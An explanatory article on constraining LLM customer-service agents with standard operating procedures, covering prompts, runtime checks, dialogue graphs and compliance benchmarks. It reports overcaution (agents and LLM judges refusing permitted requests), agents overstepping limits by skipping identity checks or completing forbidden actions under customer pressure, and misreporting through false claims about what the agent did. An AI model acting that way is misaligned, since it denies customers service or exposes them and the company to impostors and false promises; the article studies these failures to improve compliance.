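# Standard operating procedures as constraints on customer-service dialogue agents: prompts, runtime checks and training

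## What an SOP asks of a customer-service agent

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a company's written steps, conditions and prohibitions for handling one kind of request. *Guidance for Preparing Standard Operating Procedures* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2001) defines SOPs more broadly, as written instructions that document "a routine or repetitive activity", and its examples include water sampling and culturing algae. In customer service the activity is a conversation, for which human call-centre staff often use a script. Companies now give the same documents to agents built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. An agent that talks with a customer to complete a defined task, such as a refund or a booking, is called a task-oriented dialogue agent. The usual way to make it follow the SOP is to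 paste the SOP into the model's instructions, which does not enforce compliance.

### What the document contains

The retail procedure in *τ²-Bench* (Barres and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents, is a good public example. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. Before it cancels, modifies, returns or exchanges anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. It must refuse requests about any other customer. It may make only one tool call (a structured request by the model to run an outside function, such as reading an account or issuing a refund) at a time. It must transfer the customer to a human "if and only if" the request is beyond what it can do, and then send a fixed sentence announcing the transfer. The original version of these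 rules, in *τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024), also bans made-up information and subjective recommendations.

An SOP can include preconditions, ordered steps, a required statement, prohibitions and an escalation rule. It can also branch, as in a loan application, which *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) represents as a graph running from identity verification through credit, financial and risk assessment to a decision. The result of each step determines which one comes next.

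Because of the words "if and only if", an agent breaks the procedure if it passes every awkward request to a human, and also if it never passes one on. Over-refusal, which means declining a request that the SOP permits, also breaks the procedure.

A smaller, invented procedure is easier to keep in mind. Suppose an online shop gives its agent these rules for refunds:

1. Confirm the customer's identity before doing anything with the account.
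2. Then check the order date, and refuse a refund on an order more than 30 days old.
3. Issue refunds of up to $200.
4. Send any larger refund to a human colleague.
5. Never promise a date on which the money will arrive.

The identity check is a precondition for every later step, and the order date and amount determine which branch the agent takes. The ban on promising a date governs only what the agent tells the customer, so nobody could tell from the shop's database whether the agent had followed it.

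### The right result by the wrong route

Suppose a customer asks for $80 back on a ten-day-old order, and the agent pays without checking who she is. She happens to be the real customer, so the money reaches the right person and the accounts are correct. The agent has still failed at procedural compliance, which means taking the required steps in an allowed order. The identity check exists to catch impostors, and an agent that skips it can't tell them from real customers. In the loan example of Balaji and colleagues, an agent that skips the risk assessment and goes straight to approval gives the customer what she wanted but leaves the lender with an unassessed risk.

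*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a case from an airline simulation in which the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A customer with seven reservations suspected that she had booked some by mistake. The agent looked them all up, found the clashes and cancelled the two she picked. The benchmark gave the agent full marks because the database ended in the correct state. The researchers then ran their own tool, AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks whether the trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results, follows them. AgentPex gave the agent 85 out of 100. Four times, the agent had combined a tool call with a message to the customer, which the airline's rules forbid. It had also broken the ban on subjective comments by remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and it had not looked the bookings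 up again to confirm the cancellations.

None of this hurt the customer, and the missing confirmation is the weakest of the three complaints because it departed from a plan that AgentPex had itself predicted. More serious slips are common, though. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on the retail and airline tasks of *τ-bench*. They found that 27–78% of the reported successes involved a hidden violation, and even the low end is far too high for a bank. Their category of "corrupt successes" is broad, covering forbidden actions, false statements about the company's rules and false claims about what the agent had done, but also unanswered customer questions. GPT-5 did the grading, with a manual analysis of 131 cases, so the exact percentages depend a good deal on the judge.

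### Where the law fixes the order

In some businesses the law governs the route, most clearly in debt collection. Under US rules (eCFR, *Communications in connection with debt collection*, as of August 2026), a collector may not communicate about a debt with anyone except the consumer and a short list of others, such as the consumer's attorney and the creditor. If someone else answers the phone, the collector may try to find out where the consumer lives or works, but must not say that the consumer owes anything, and may name the collection firm only if expressly asked.

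Once the consumer is on the line, the collector must disclose the debt rather than conceal it. In the first communication, the collector must say that it is attempting to collect a debt and that it will use any information obtained for that purpose. It must also provide details such as the creditor's name, the amount and the right to dispute the debt, either in that communication or within five days. These provisions do not explicitly tell the collector to verify identity first, but the two duties together require it, because the collector must tell the debtor something it may tell hardly anybody else.

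Thai law has similar rules. Under the *Debt Collection Act, B.E. 2558* (2015; Office of the Council of State of Thailand, unofficial translation), a collector who reaches someone other than the debtor may ask only how to contact the debtor, while an agent collecting on a creditor's behalf must tell the debtor the agent's name, the creditor's name and the amount owed. The two countries' rules differ in details that a careless SOP author could get wrong. The American rule counts a spouse as the consumer for this purpose, whereas a collector in Thailand may tell a spouse about the debt only if the spouse asks why the collector is calling, and then only as much as necessary. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026) trained a small voice agent for Thai collection calls and conclude in *Following the Flow the Law Requires* that an agent that says all the right sentences in the wrong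 order is still non-compliant.

Debt collectors can be penalised for breaking the rules whether or not the debtor eventually pays. The American statute, in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, makes a collector who fails to comply with any provision liable for actual damages, up to $1,000 more in an individual suit, and the other side's legal costs. It allows a defence for unintentional errors, but only if the collector maintained "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid any such error". The wording dates from 1977 and leaves open whether an SOP pasted into a model's instructions would count as such a procedure. In Thailand, revealing a debt to an outsider can bring up to a year in prison. A collector who fails to state the creditor or the amount is first ordered to correct the failure, and is fined only for ignoring the order.

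Companies not covered by such a regime are still subject to ordinary liability law. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets relying on the chatbot's answer and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

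In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the case has no particular bearing on LLMs. It does show why rules about what an agent says matter, since the airline was liable even though the correct written policy was one click away. A refund agent that promises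 money by Friday exposes the shop to a similar claim.

### Telephone menus and hand-written flows

Companies automated such conversations long before LLMs, mostly by limiting what the caller could say. An interactive voice response system, or telephone menu, leads callers through a fixed tree of prompts. *Spoken Dialogue Technology* (McTear, 2002) describes the speech-driven equivalent, the finite-state system, which most commercial products of the time used. At each step the program plays a prompt, listens for a few expected words and follows the matching branch.

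This is close to ideal for compliance. If the only path to "issue refund" runs through "check identity" and "check order date", no caller can persuade the system to skip either check. In *Where Do We Go from Here?*, Pieraccini and Huerta (2008) call the governing principle "VUI-completeness" (VUI stands for voice user interface). Designers specify the system's behaviour for every possible situation, down to the wording of the prompts, and every call ends either with the caller completing the task as designed or with a fallback, such as a transfer to an operator. The client can approve the whole specification in advance. Pieraccini and Huerta also defend the restriction on usability grounds, because with the speech recognition of the day, callers completed more tasks when they were closely guided than when they spoke freely.

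The systems coped badly with anything their designers had not foreseen. In McTear's sample exchange, a traveller answers "Friday", the system asks whether that was Sunday, the traveller says no, and the system can only repeat the original question. Callers could not raise a new topic or ask their own questions. Some menus failed even when the speech recognition worked. Pieraccini and Huerta point out that most people who call a computer help desk do not know whether their problem is with hardware, software or networking.

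Developers loosened the design with frame-based systems, which fill in a form and accept several items at once, and with statistical classifiers, which sort free speech into a fixed list of intents. But a classifier still relies on each utterance belonging somewhere on its list. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues note that real users regularly go outside it, while every new client or revised procedure requires developers to write more flows. A caller's request can be clear and still fit no branch, for example if she explains that her husband placed the order, that they have since moved house and that only one of the two kettles was broken.

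### How an LLM agent works, and where a rule can act

An LLM handles that caller easily because of how the agent runs. The operator writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the customer's messages, and usually puts the SOP in it. When the customer writes about her kettle, the surrounding program sends the model the system prompt, a description of the available tools and her message. The model produces a reply, such as a request for her email address, or a tool call, such as a lookup of the account under that address. If it produces a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which may then call another tool or answer the customer. Her next message starts the cycle again.

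The model can act on the shop's database only by producing a request, which ordinary software carries out. It receives the SOP as text, alongside the customer's pleas and the tool results, and no step in this basic loop checks the model's next move against the rules.

A rule that exists only in that text is a soft constraint, because nothing outside the model enforces it. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for prompts that fail to enforce mandatory disclaimers or bans on commitments, and proposes a training method, GOPO, as a remedy. A hard constraint prevents a violating action from taking effect, whatever the model outputs.

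If the $200 limit is only in the system prompt and a customer argues movingly for a $900 refund, the model will probably refuse, but if it doesn't, it produces a refund call for $900 and the money goes out. The shop could instead put the limit into the refund function, which would reject any larger amount. This is runtime enforcement, meaning code outside the model that limits, checks or blocks its actions during the conversation. The customer may still persuade the model to try the refund, but the attempt will fail. The shop could also use trained enforcement, which changes the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that it follows procedures more often. With training alone, the $900 call would be rarer but still possible, and it would still go through if the model made it. A company can combine the prompt, runtime enforcement and training.

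However, code does not always yield a hard constraint. A program can compare a refund with the limit, and it can look up a record of the identity check before it allows any refund. Promises are harder to check because they have no fixed wording. "You'll have it by Friday" and "most people see it within the week" may both breach the ban, and a filter that catches every such phrasing will also block harmless sentences. One solution is to stop the model from writing its own sentences. The collection agent of Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues can only choose sentences from a catalogue that the client has approved, so it cannot make a forbidden statement. This restores part of the old telephone menu's guarantee, although the model can still pick an approved sentence at the wrong moment.

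## Ways of writing a procedure for an agent

A company could give the model the five refund rules in their original prose, or rewrite them as a decision tree, a graph or something close to a computer program. Both ordinary software and the model can read the more formal versions, but each leaves out something that was in the prose.

### Prose, with and without keywords

Written for human staff, the refund SOP might look like this:

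> Make sure you know who you're talking to before you discuss an order. We give refunds for 30 days, and you can approve up to $200 yourself. Pass anything bigger to a colleague. Please don't tell customers when the money will arrive, because that depends on their bank.

This version gives a reason for the last rule, so the agent can tell an anxious customer something useful instead of just declining to name a date. People and models can also work from the same text, which *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) counts as an advantage of natural-language instructions. But this version doesn't specify whether the 30 days run from the order or from delivery, or what counts as knowing who the customer is. A new employee would have to ask about these points, while a model may guess.

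Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, borrow a remedy from internet engineering. RFC 2119, a 1997 guide to the wording of technical standards, gives fixed meanings to MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and MAY, so that readers can tell requirements from recommendations. A refund SOP in this style might read:

> The agent MUST call `verify_identity` with the customer's email address before any other tool. It MUST then call `get_order`, and MUST refuse the refund if `order_date` is more than 30 days ago. For an eligible refund of $200 or less, it MUST call `issue_refund`. For a larger eligible refund, it MUST call `transfer_to_human`. It MUST NOT say when the money will arrive. It MAY explain that the timing depends on the customer's bank.

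The MAY is useful against over-refusal, because it tells the agent that it can talk about timing in general terms.

Schabert and Peters compared wordings on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model. They took the procedures from Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Bench*, a collection of expert-written industrial SOPs from Amazon. The results are averages over 12 domains:

| Wording of the SOP in the prompt | Correct answers | Correct answers from runs that followed the procedure |
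|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Plain prose plus a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| MUST/SHOULD version | 82.6% | 78.4% |

The keywords themselves account for little of the jump. In early experiments, Schabert and Peters inserted only the keywords and saw almost no improvement. The version that worked also matched each step to an exact tool with its parameter names, stated the decision thresholds and covered edge cases. A tool list at the end of the prose did not help either, so naming each tool at the step where the agent needs it probably matters, but the comparison can't separate that from the effect of the thresholds and edge cases. The researchers also corrected mistakes in the rewritten SOPs for four domains after pilot runs on the same tasks, which may explain some of the gain.

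One drawback of the precise wording was that about 4 of its 82.6 points came from runs in which the model called fewer than half of the expected tools, compared with 0.2 points for plain prose. Schabert and Peters think the more exact text let the model infer answers without looking anything up. In the shop, an agent that has read "30 days" and hears that the customer ordered last week can approve the refund without opening the order.

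Even the 78.4% is generous, since a run counted as following the procedure if it called half of the expected tools, in any order and with any arguments. Many of the domains are also back-office work, such as classifying dangerous goods, so the gain may not be the same size in conversations. It still seems sound for SOP authors to work on tool names, thresholds and exceptions before capital letters.

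### If-then rules

The same procedure as nested conditions looks like this:

```
If the customer asks for a refund:
  Verify the customer's identity.
  If identity is not confirmed: do not discuss the account.
  If identity is confirmed:
    Check the order date.
    If the order is more than 30 days old: refuse.
    Otherwise:
      If the refund is $200 or less: issue it.
      If it is more than $200: transfer to a human.
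```

The indentation preserves the order of the steps, and every case has an outcome. The ban on promising a date applies on every branch, so the author has to put it in a separate list of general rules.

Realistic instructions branch much more. Ghazarian and colleagues produced 55 documents in this form, one for each kind of request in ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations between people. A condition splits into 2.2 branches on average, and the documents nest conditions up to four levels deep. When a customer wants to return something in the wrong size, the agent asks for a name or account ID, then for a username, email address and order ID, and then for the customer's membership level. Guests have 30 days to return the item, bronze members 90 days and silver members six months, while gold members have no limit. Customers who miss the deadline can still return the item with a receipt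 or the original packaging. If the return is allowed, the agent takes an address, asks how the customer wants to send the item back and provides a label.

ABCD's own guideline for this return lists five action names in sequence, from pulling up the account to updating the order. It omits the deadlines, so nobody could use it to tell a correct refusal from a wrong one.

The longer document also has a fault. Its branch for customers who ask about the return policy gives guests 30 days and mentions no exception for receipts, so a guest with a 40-day-old jacket and a receipt would be told "no" if she asked about the policy and "yes" if she asked to return the jacket. Ghazarian and colleagues had an LLM write the documents from the conversations, and human annotators judged 82% of the document-conversation pairs accurate, so the LLM may have introduced the inconsistency. Such inconsistencies are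 still worth looking for in a long SOP, especially after the Air Canada case. Companies' real procedures can be large. *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, draws 397 test cases with 3,422 subtasks from only 23 business scenarios.

Ghazarian and colleagues also tested whether the layout of the rules matters. They flattened the nested rules into a list of independent ones, then put the flattened rules into JSON, a structured data format. Six models from 2024 and 2025 had to identify the relevant instruction and the next action at each point in a conversation. Nested rules worked best for three models, flattened rules for two and JSON for one. The researchers describe this as a preference for nesting, but three out of six is weak evidence, and an SOP author can reasonably choose whichever layout is easiest to maintain.

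The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found the right instruction 83% of the time but got both the instruction and the next action right only 39% of the time. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which accepted only the next action in the recorded human workflow. When the models instead had to write a compliant reply, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95%, but it was also the judge. In a separate test, it correctly distinguished compliant replies from violations only 76% of the time, when chance was 50%.

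Flattening has a drawback that these scores don't reflect. A flattened refund rule would be "If identity is confirmed, the order is at most 30 days old, and the refund is at most $200, issue the refund." Each rule makes sense alone, which helps when a program retrieves only the relevant ones. But the refund rule no longer requires the agent to confirm identity before checking the other two conditions.

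### And, or and chain

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, a test of procedure-following that they later retitled *SOPBench*, have a vocabulary that preserves this difference. They attach conditions to each action that can resolve a customer's request. An action may have a single condition, or several that they combine in one of three ways:

- **And**: all the conditions must hold.
- **Or**: any one of them is enough.
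- **Chain**: all of them must hold, and the agent must check them in a fixed order.

Authors can nest these combinations inside one another. Suppose that the refund shop, like the retailer in *τ²-Bench*, accepts either an email address or a name and zip code as identification. The condition for a refund is then:

```
issue_refund requires CHAIN:
  1. OR:
       the email address matches the account
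       AND: the name matches, the zip code matches
  2. AND:
       the order is at most 30 days old
       the refund is at most $200
```

Each condition has the value 1 (satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied), and a function combines these values into a single 1 or 0 for the action. With three conditions, "and" permits the refund in only one of the eight possible combinations, while "or" permits it in seven. A chain permits the refund in the same case as "and", but it also requires the agent to check the conditions in order. An agent that tells an impostor when the last order was placed before checking their identity has broken the chain, even if it then correctly refuses the refund.

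Each condition also comes with the tools that can verify it, and those tools may have conditions of their own. A program can therefore work out every lookup that must come before a refund, and Li, Huang and colleagues use this to score agents automatically. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compiles SOP constraints into executable pseudo-code.

A condition tree is limited because it covers only one action. An $80 refund on a 40-day-old order and a $900 refund on a recent one both fail the tree above, but the SOP requires the agent to refuse the first and transfer the second to a human colleague. `transfer_to_human` therefore needs its own tree, with the amount condition reversed. Rules about what the agent may say, such as the ban on promising a date, must be written elsewhere.

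### Graphs of states and actions

A directed graph starts from where the conversation is and lists what may come next. Developers often store it as an adjacency list, in which each line gives a node and the nodes that can follow it:

```
verify identity  → confirmed | not confirmed
not confirmed    → verify identity | end
confirmed        → check order
check order      → too old | small refund | large refund
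too old          → refuse
small refund     → issue refund
large refund     → transfer to human
```

The graph captures the order and the branches, and a program can look up the allowed next steps instantly. It resembles an old telephone menu, except that a language model can recognise which branch the customer's words belong to. The graph has no node for a customer who interrupts to ask whether the replacement kettle comes in red, and adding nodes for such questions at every step would soon make it unreadable.

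In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (October 2026), Li, Chang and colleagues built an agent for calls that sell financial products. The agent follows a graph of stages such as opening remarks, product introduction and channel guidance. At each turn it may only stay at its current stage or move to a permitted next one, so it can answer a stray question without losing its place.

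The surrounding program retrieves possible next stages and a reply template for each, discards those that the graph doesn't allow from the current stage, and puts the rest into the prompt. The model, DeepSeek-R1, then returns its chosen stage and its reply. Li, Chang and colleagues describe this filter on the model's input but no check on its output, so the program might still accept a disallowed stage if the model chose one. The agent can also make mistakes within an allowed stage, such as misquoting an interest rate during the product introduction. Their experiments measured how realistic their simulated customers were, not whether the agent complied, so the design shows how developers now use such graphs but not how well the graphs work.

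### ChatSOP: searching ahead on the graph

*ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent take actions outside the graph. The graph's nodes are either agent actions, such as "verify identity", or user states, such as "is the cardholder". The paper calls the actions in the graph controllable, because omitting or altering one can break the business process. It calls actions outside the graph proactive, such as answering a question or trying to persuade a hesitant customer. In a call about activating a credit card, the agent must verify identity before it introduces the offer, but it can calm the customer's worries about fees whenever they come up.

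Before the conversation, an LLM receives a description of the task and a list of nodes, and predicts how the nodes connect. The best model, a fine-tuned Qwen1.5-72B, recovered 74% of the correct paths through the graph, and 20% of the paths it proposed were wrong. A company with an approved SOP would do better to have someone draw the graph by hand.

During the conversation, the system chooses each action by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out possible futures and spends most effort on the promising ones. The search starts from the current point in the dialogue and repeats four steps:

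1. **Selection.** The program walks down the tree of futures it has explored so far. At each level it picks the action with the highest value of Q + w√(ln N / n). Q is the action's estimated value, N is how often the search has visited the current point, and n is how often it has tried this action. The second term favours actions that the search has neglected, and w, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly.
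2. **Expansion.** At the edge of the explored tree, the program adds new candidates. It uses the part of the SOP graph around the current node, including the next two levels, while the LLM proposes possible continuations. The agent can therefore consider actions that are not in the graph.
3. **Simulation.** The LLM plays the conversation forward from each candidate, guided by the SOP.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program scores the result and updates Q for every action along the path. The score combines the LLM's own yes-or-no judgements of whether the action makes sense with a value for how the conversation ended: 0.7 for success, 0.3 for ending without it and 0 for anything else.

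After three rounds, the agent takes the action with the highest Q and the LLM writes the reply. The graph influences which futures the search considers, but the agent can still choose a different one, so the SOP is a soft constraint.

Li, Peng and colleagues tested the method on Chinese dialogues that GPT-4o had written and people had corrected. GPT-3.5 chose the right action in 48.57% of turns with no SOP, 63.24% with the SOP in the prompt, and 76.52% with the SOP and the search. The reported gain of 27.95 points is the difference between the first and last scores, so a little over half of it came from adding the SOP to the prompt. GPT-4o scored 69.64%, 82.09% and 86.37% under the same three conditions, so the search added about 4 points.

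Llama3-70B, by contrast, scored 65.43% without the SOP, only 52.24% with the SOP in the prompt, and 78.35% with the search. The graph evidently contained useful information that the model could not use when given it as text.

The search raised the cost per turn on Llama3-70B about eightfold, from $0.055 to $0.456, and even GPT-4o with the search got every turn right in only 46% of conversations. These models are old, and the search helped the stronger GPT-4o less, which suggests that a current model would benefit less. The split between controllable and proactive actions seems likely to stay useful longer than the search, because whoever writes the SOP can use it to decide what to leave out of the graph.

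### Likely moves and allowed moves

Companies usually have records of past conversations as well as an SOP, and the graph can be built from both. *Guideline Compliance in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a system called GuidedTOD, which uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. GuidedTOD first connects the action sequences in the company's guidelines into a graph. It then counts how often human agents moved from each action to each other action. If agents checked an order 100 times and issued a refund next in 90 of those cases, that move has a probability of 0.9.

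A small language model, trained on the same conversations, reads the dialogue and proposes several next actions with probabilities of its own. GuidedTOD ranks them by a weighted sum:

score = α · log(model's probability) + (1 − α) · log(chain's probability)

The researchers set α to 0.9, which gives the chain a weight of 0.1. A larger GPT model receives the winning action as a hint for writing the reply. On ABCD, the chain raised the share of successful dialogues from 29% to 54%. MultiWOZ is a set of booking and travel conversations, and the researchers had to extract guidelines for it from the data. There, the share rose from 21% to 28%.

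This is a large improvement for a table of frequencies, but the frequencies describe what staff usually did. Suppose that 98% of the shop's eligible refunds were small enough to pay at once, and agents passed the other 2% to a colleague. If a customer now asks for $900, the only allowed move is the transfer, but the chain gives it a probability of 0.02 because that probability depends on the last action and not on the amount. With α at 0.9, GuidedTOD still chooses the transfer if the language model gives it about 1.5 times the probability of paying. With α at 0.6, the language model would have to give it more than 13 times the probability. In the actual experiments, lowering α from 0.9 to 0.6 cut action-prediction accuracy on ABCD from 79% to 72%.

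The opposite error is worse for compliance. If staff sometimes skipped the identity check, the records include that move. Wen, Zhong and colleagues' algorithm, as published, gives a positive probability to any recorded move between known actions, whether or not the guidelines include it. It gives zero probability to an allowed move that nobody made. The tests would not expose either problem, because they score the system on how well it matches what human agents did.

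A company that wants to use its records can avoid this by first removing every move that the SOP forbids in the customer's actual circumstances, including the amount and the result of the identity check. It can then rank the remaining moves by how often staff made them.

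## How compliance is measured

The quickest way to grade a customer-service agent is to compare the company's database after the conversation with what it should contain. *τ²-Bench* mostly works this way, but its airline tasks also require the agent to tell the customer certain facts, and some of its retail tasks also check whether certain statements about the conversation are true. A program can compare two databases instantly and always gives the same answer. But the database can be correct even when the agent skipped a step, as with the $80 refund paid without an identity check.

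### What the final database leaves out

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes an audit of 1,368 retail trials from *τ²-Bench*. In 17 trials, the agent opened product records before authenticating the customer, and 13 of these trials still earned full marks. In two other trials that earned full marks, the agent changed an address without getting the customer's confirmation. The retail scoring criteria don't cover either rule. The benchmark's tools do reject some forbidden operations, and the agent can lose marks for a violation that changes the final database.

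Early access to product records happened in only about 1% of trials, but researchers find a much larger share of flawed successes when they check more rules. Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex to examine 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received full marks, and found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). Most of the violations were minor. Across all of that model's conversations, 449 of the 723 violations involved messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

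Of the three models in the study, o4-mini had by far the highest score for following workflow rules, but it was the only one that skipped a required authentication, which it did seven times. This was the most worrying violation, because a bank would surely prefer 449 badly timed messages to seven skipped authentications.

### SOPBench's three checks

In SOPBench, Li, Huang and colleagues write each action's conditions twice: as text in the agent's prompt, and as code in a second copy of the system, which has the same tools and starting database. The agent has only the text to go on, while the copy refuses any action whose conditions don't hold. A program then applies three checks:

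1. **Was each action allowed?** When the agent calls an action that resolves a request, such as issuing a refund, the code tests whether the conditions for it hold.
2. **Do the databases match?** At the end of the task, the agent's database must be identical to that of the rule-enforcing copy.
3. **Did the verifications come first?** The program compares the agent's tool calls with a graph of which lookups must precede which actions.

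The agent passes a task only if it passes all three checks, each of which catches a different mistake. If it pays $900 after all the right lookups, it fails the first check. If it does the lookups but refuses an eligible $80 refund, it has done nothing forbidden, but it fails the second check because its database lacks a refund that the copy contains. If it pays the $80 without opening the order, and the order happens to be ten days old, the action was allowed and the databases match, but it fails the third check because it guessed that the order was eligible.

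The researchers generate tasks by varying which conditions hold, and an LLM writes the customer's details to fit. This gives them many forbidden requests that differ from a permitted one in a single respect, such as one about an order that is slightly too old. None of the three checks covers the wording of the agent's messages, so an agent could pass even if it promised every customer money by Friday.

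The first results, from March 2025, covered 663 tasks in banking, healthcare, libraries, online shopping and motor-vehicle administration. GPT-4o passed 69%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 42% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were expensive to run, so Li, Huang and colleagues tested them only on the healthcare tasks. OpenAI's o1 passed 92% of these and DeepSeek-R1 55%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

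Scores fell when the simulated customer pressed the agent to ignore the rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the worst result, passing 25% of healthcare tasks, down from 39% in the main results.

Those models are now obsolete, and later ones break the rules less. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, analysed recorded SOPBench conversations from 23 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed a forbidden action in 417 of these conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 240, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, in 14. These are counts, not failure rates, so small differences between models mean little, but the fall is steep. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better still, though a model could also lower its count by refusing more often.

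Amazon's *SOP-Bench*, from which Schabert and Peters took their procedures, is a different benchmark from the similarly named SOPBench. Nandi and colleagues built it with 2,411 tasks, 208 of them in customer service. An agent succeeds if its final output matches the reference answer, so it can succeed without running the whole procedure. The order of its steps does not affect the score.

The Amazon results also show that using a newer model does not guarantee a better score. On the customer-service tasks, the best combination of model and agent program used Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, and got 79% right. The runner-up used Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and got 71%. Part of the difference may come from the agent programs, since Llama's alternated written reasoning with tool calls, while Claude's used the model's built-in tool calling.

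### Why permitted and forbidden requests need separate scores

An agent that refuses every refund would get a perfect score on a test containing only forbidden requests, as would an agent that grants every refund on a test containing only permitted ones.

Xiao and colleagues report separately how many permitted requests the agent completes on SOPBench and how many forbidden ones it correctly blocks. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on 40 tasks in each of seven domains. In one set-up the agent had no SOP, and in another a second LLM judged each of its tool calls against the SOP. In the table below, the last column is a simple average of the two scores, and the last row is hypothetical.

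| Set-up | Permitted requests completed | Forbidden requests blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SOP | 91% | 32% | 61.5% |
| Second LLM judges every call | 24% | 98% | 61% |
| Agent that refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 50% |

One of the first two set-ups grants about two-thirds of the requests it should refuse, and the other turns away three-quarters of the customers it should help, yet they look equally good on the average alone.

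Weighting the scores by real traffic makes this worse. In a shop where 95% of requests are permitted, the agent with no SOP would handle 88% of all requests correctly, and an agent that approved every request would handle 95% correctly. The second LLM would bring the figure down to 28%. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would pick the agent that approves everything, including forbidden refunds.

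### The chance of succeeding every time

A company runs the same procedure thousands of times, so an agent that handles a request correctly today and wrongly tomorrow is a problem even if its average success rate is high. *τ-bench* measures consistency with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass^k = p^k. For example, an agent with p = 0.9 has a pass^4 of 0.9^4, or about 0.66.

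This differs from pass@k, a common measure in programming tests of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 0.9999. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run four candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit a shop, which can't undo wrong refunds by issuing a correct one later.

To estimate pass^k from n attempts with c successes, researchers can count the groups of k attempts that contain only successes and divide by the number of all possible groups:

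pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate for k = 4 is 15/70, or 0.21. pass^k is the average of this estimate over all tasks. If there are exactly four attempts per task, pass^4 is the share of tasks on which all four succeeded.

Pass^4 also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. Of two agents that each succeed on 90% of attempts overall, one with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 0.66, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^4 of 0.9. The second agent is much easier to deploy because the company can find the tasks it fails and send them to people.

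### How much one rule can matter

Xiao and colleagues scored 4,464 recorded *τ²-Bench* conversations from four models with a stricter version of pass^4. A task counted only if all four attempts reached the right outcome and broke none of 37 rules from the benchmark's procedures. These were the rules that a program could check from the names, arguments and order of the tool calls, without looking anything up in the database, and the researchers turned them into code. Each cell in the table gives pass^4 on outcome alone, followed by the stricter score.

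| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.6% → 0% | 36.0% → 0% | 25.4% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% → 46.5% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 19.3% → 12.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.6% → 13.2% | 26.0% → 14.0% | 17.5% → 2.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.6% → 41.2% | 38.0% → 30.0% | 26.3% → 12.3% |

Claude's strict scores of zero come mainly from the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which it broke in 97–99% of the conversations that reached the right outcome. When this rule is excluded, its strict scores are 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. That removes nearly all of the loss in retail, but other violations still lower its score by 10 points in airline and about 6 in telecom.

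Dropping the rule also moves Claude from last place to first in retail. The strict score can never exceed the outcome score, so no other model's strict score in retail could exceed 52.6%, however lenient the rules.

The rule against messaging the customer in the same turn as a tool call is reasonable, because if the agent writes "I've cancelled your booking" alongside the cancellation call, the customer may read the message even though the call then fails. But "Let me look that up for you" beside a lookup is harmless, and the surrounding program could hold back any message until the tool has returned. The written procedure forbids both messages, so the strict score correctly counts both as violations, though this makes it a poor measure of danger. Companies would benefit from deciding how serious each rule is before they compare models.

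Automatic grading can overstate an agent's violations by penalizing a single act twice. Sharma and colleagues warn that AgentPex may list the ban on mixing messages and tool calls as both a workflow rule and an output rule.

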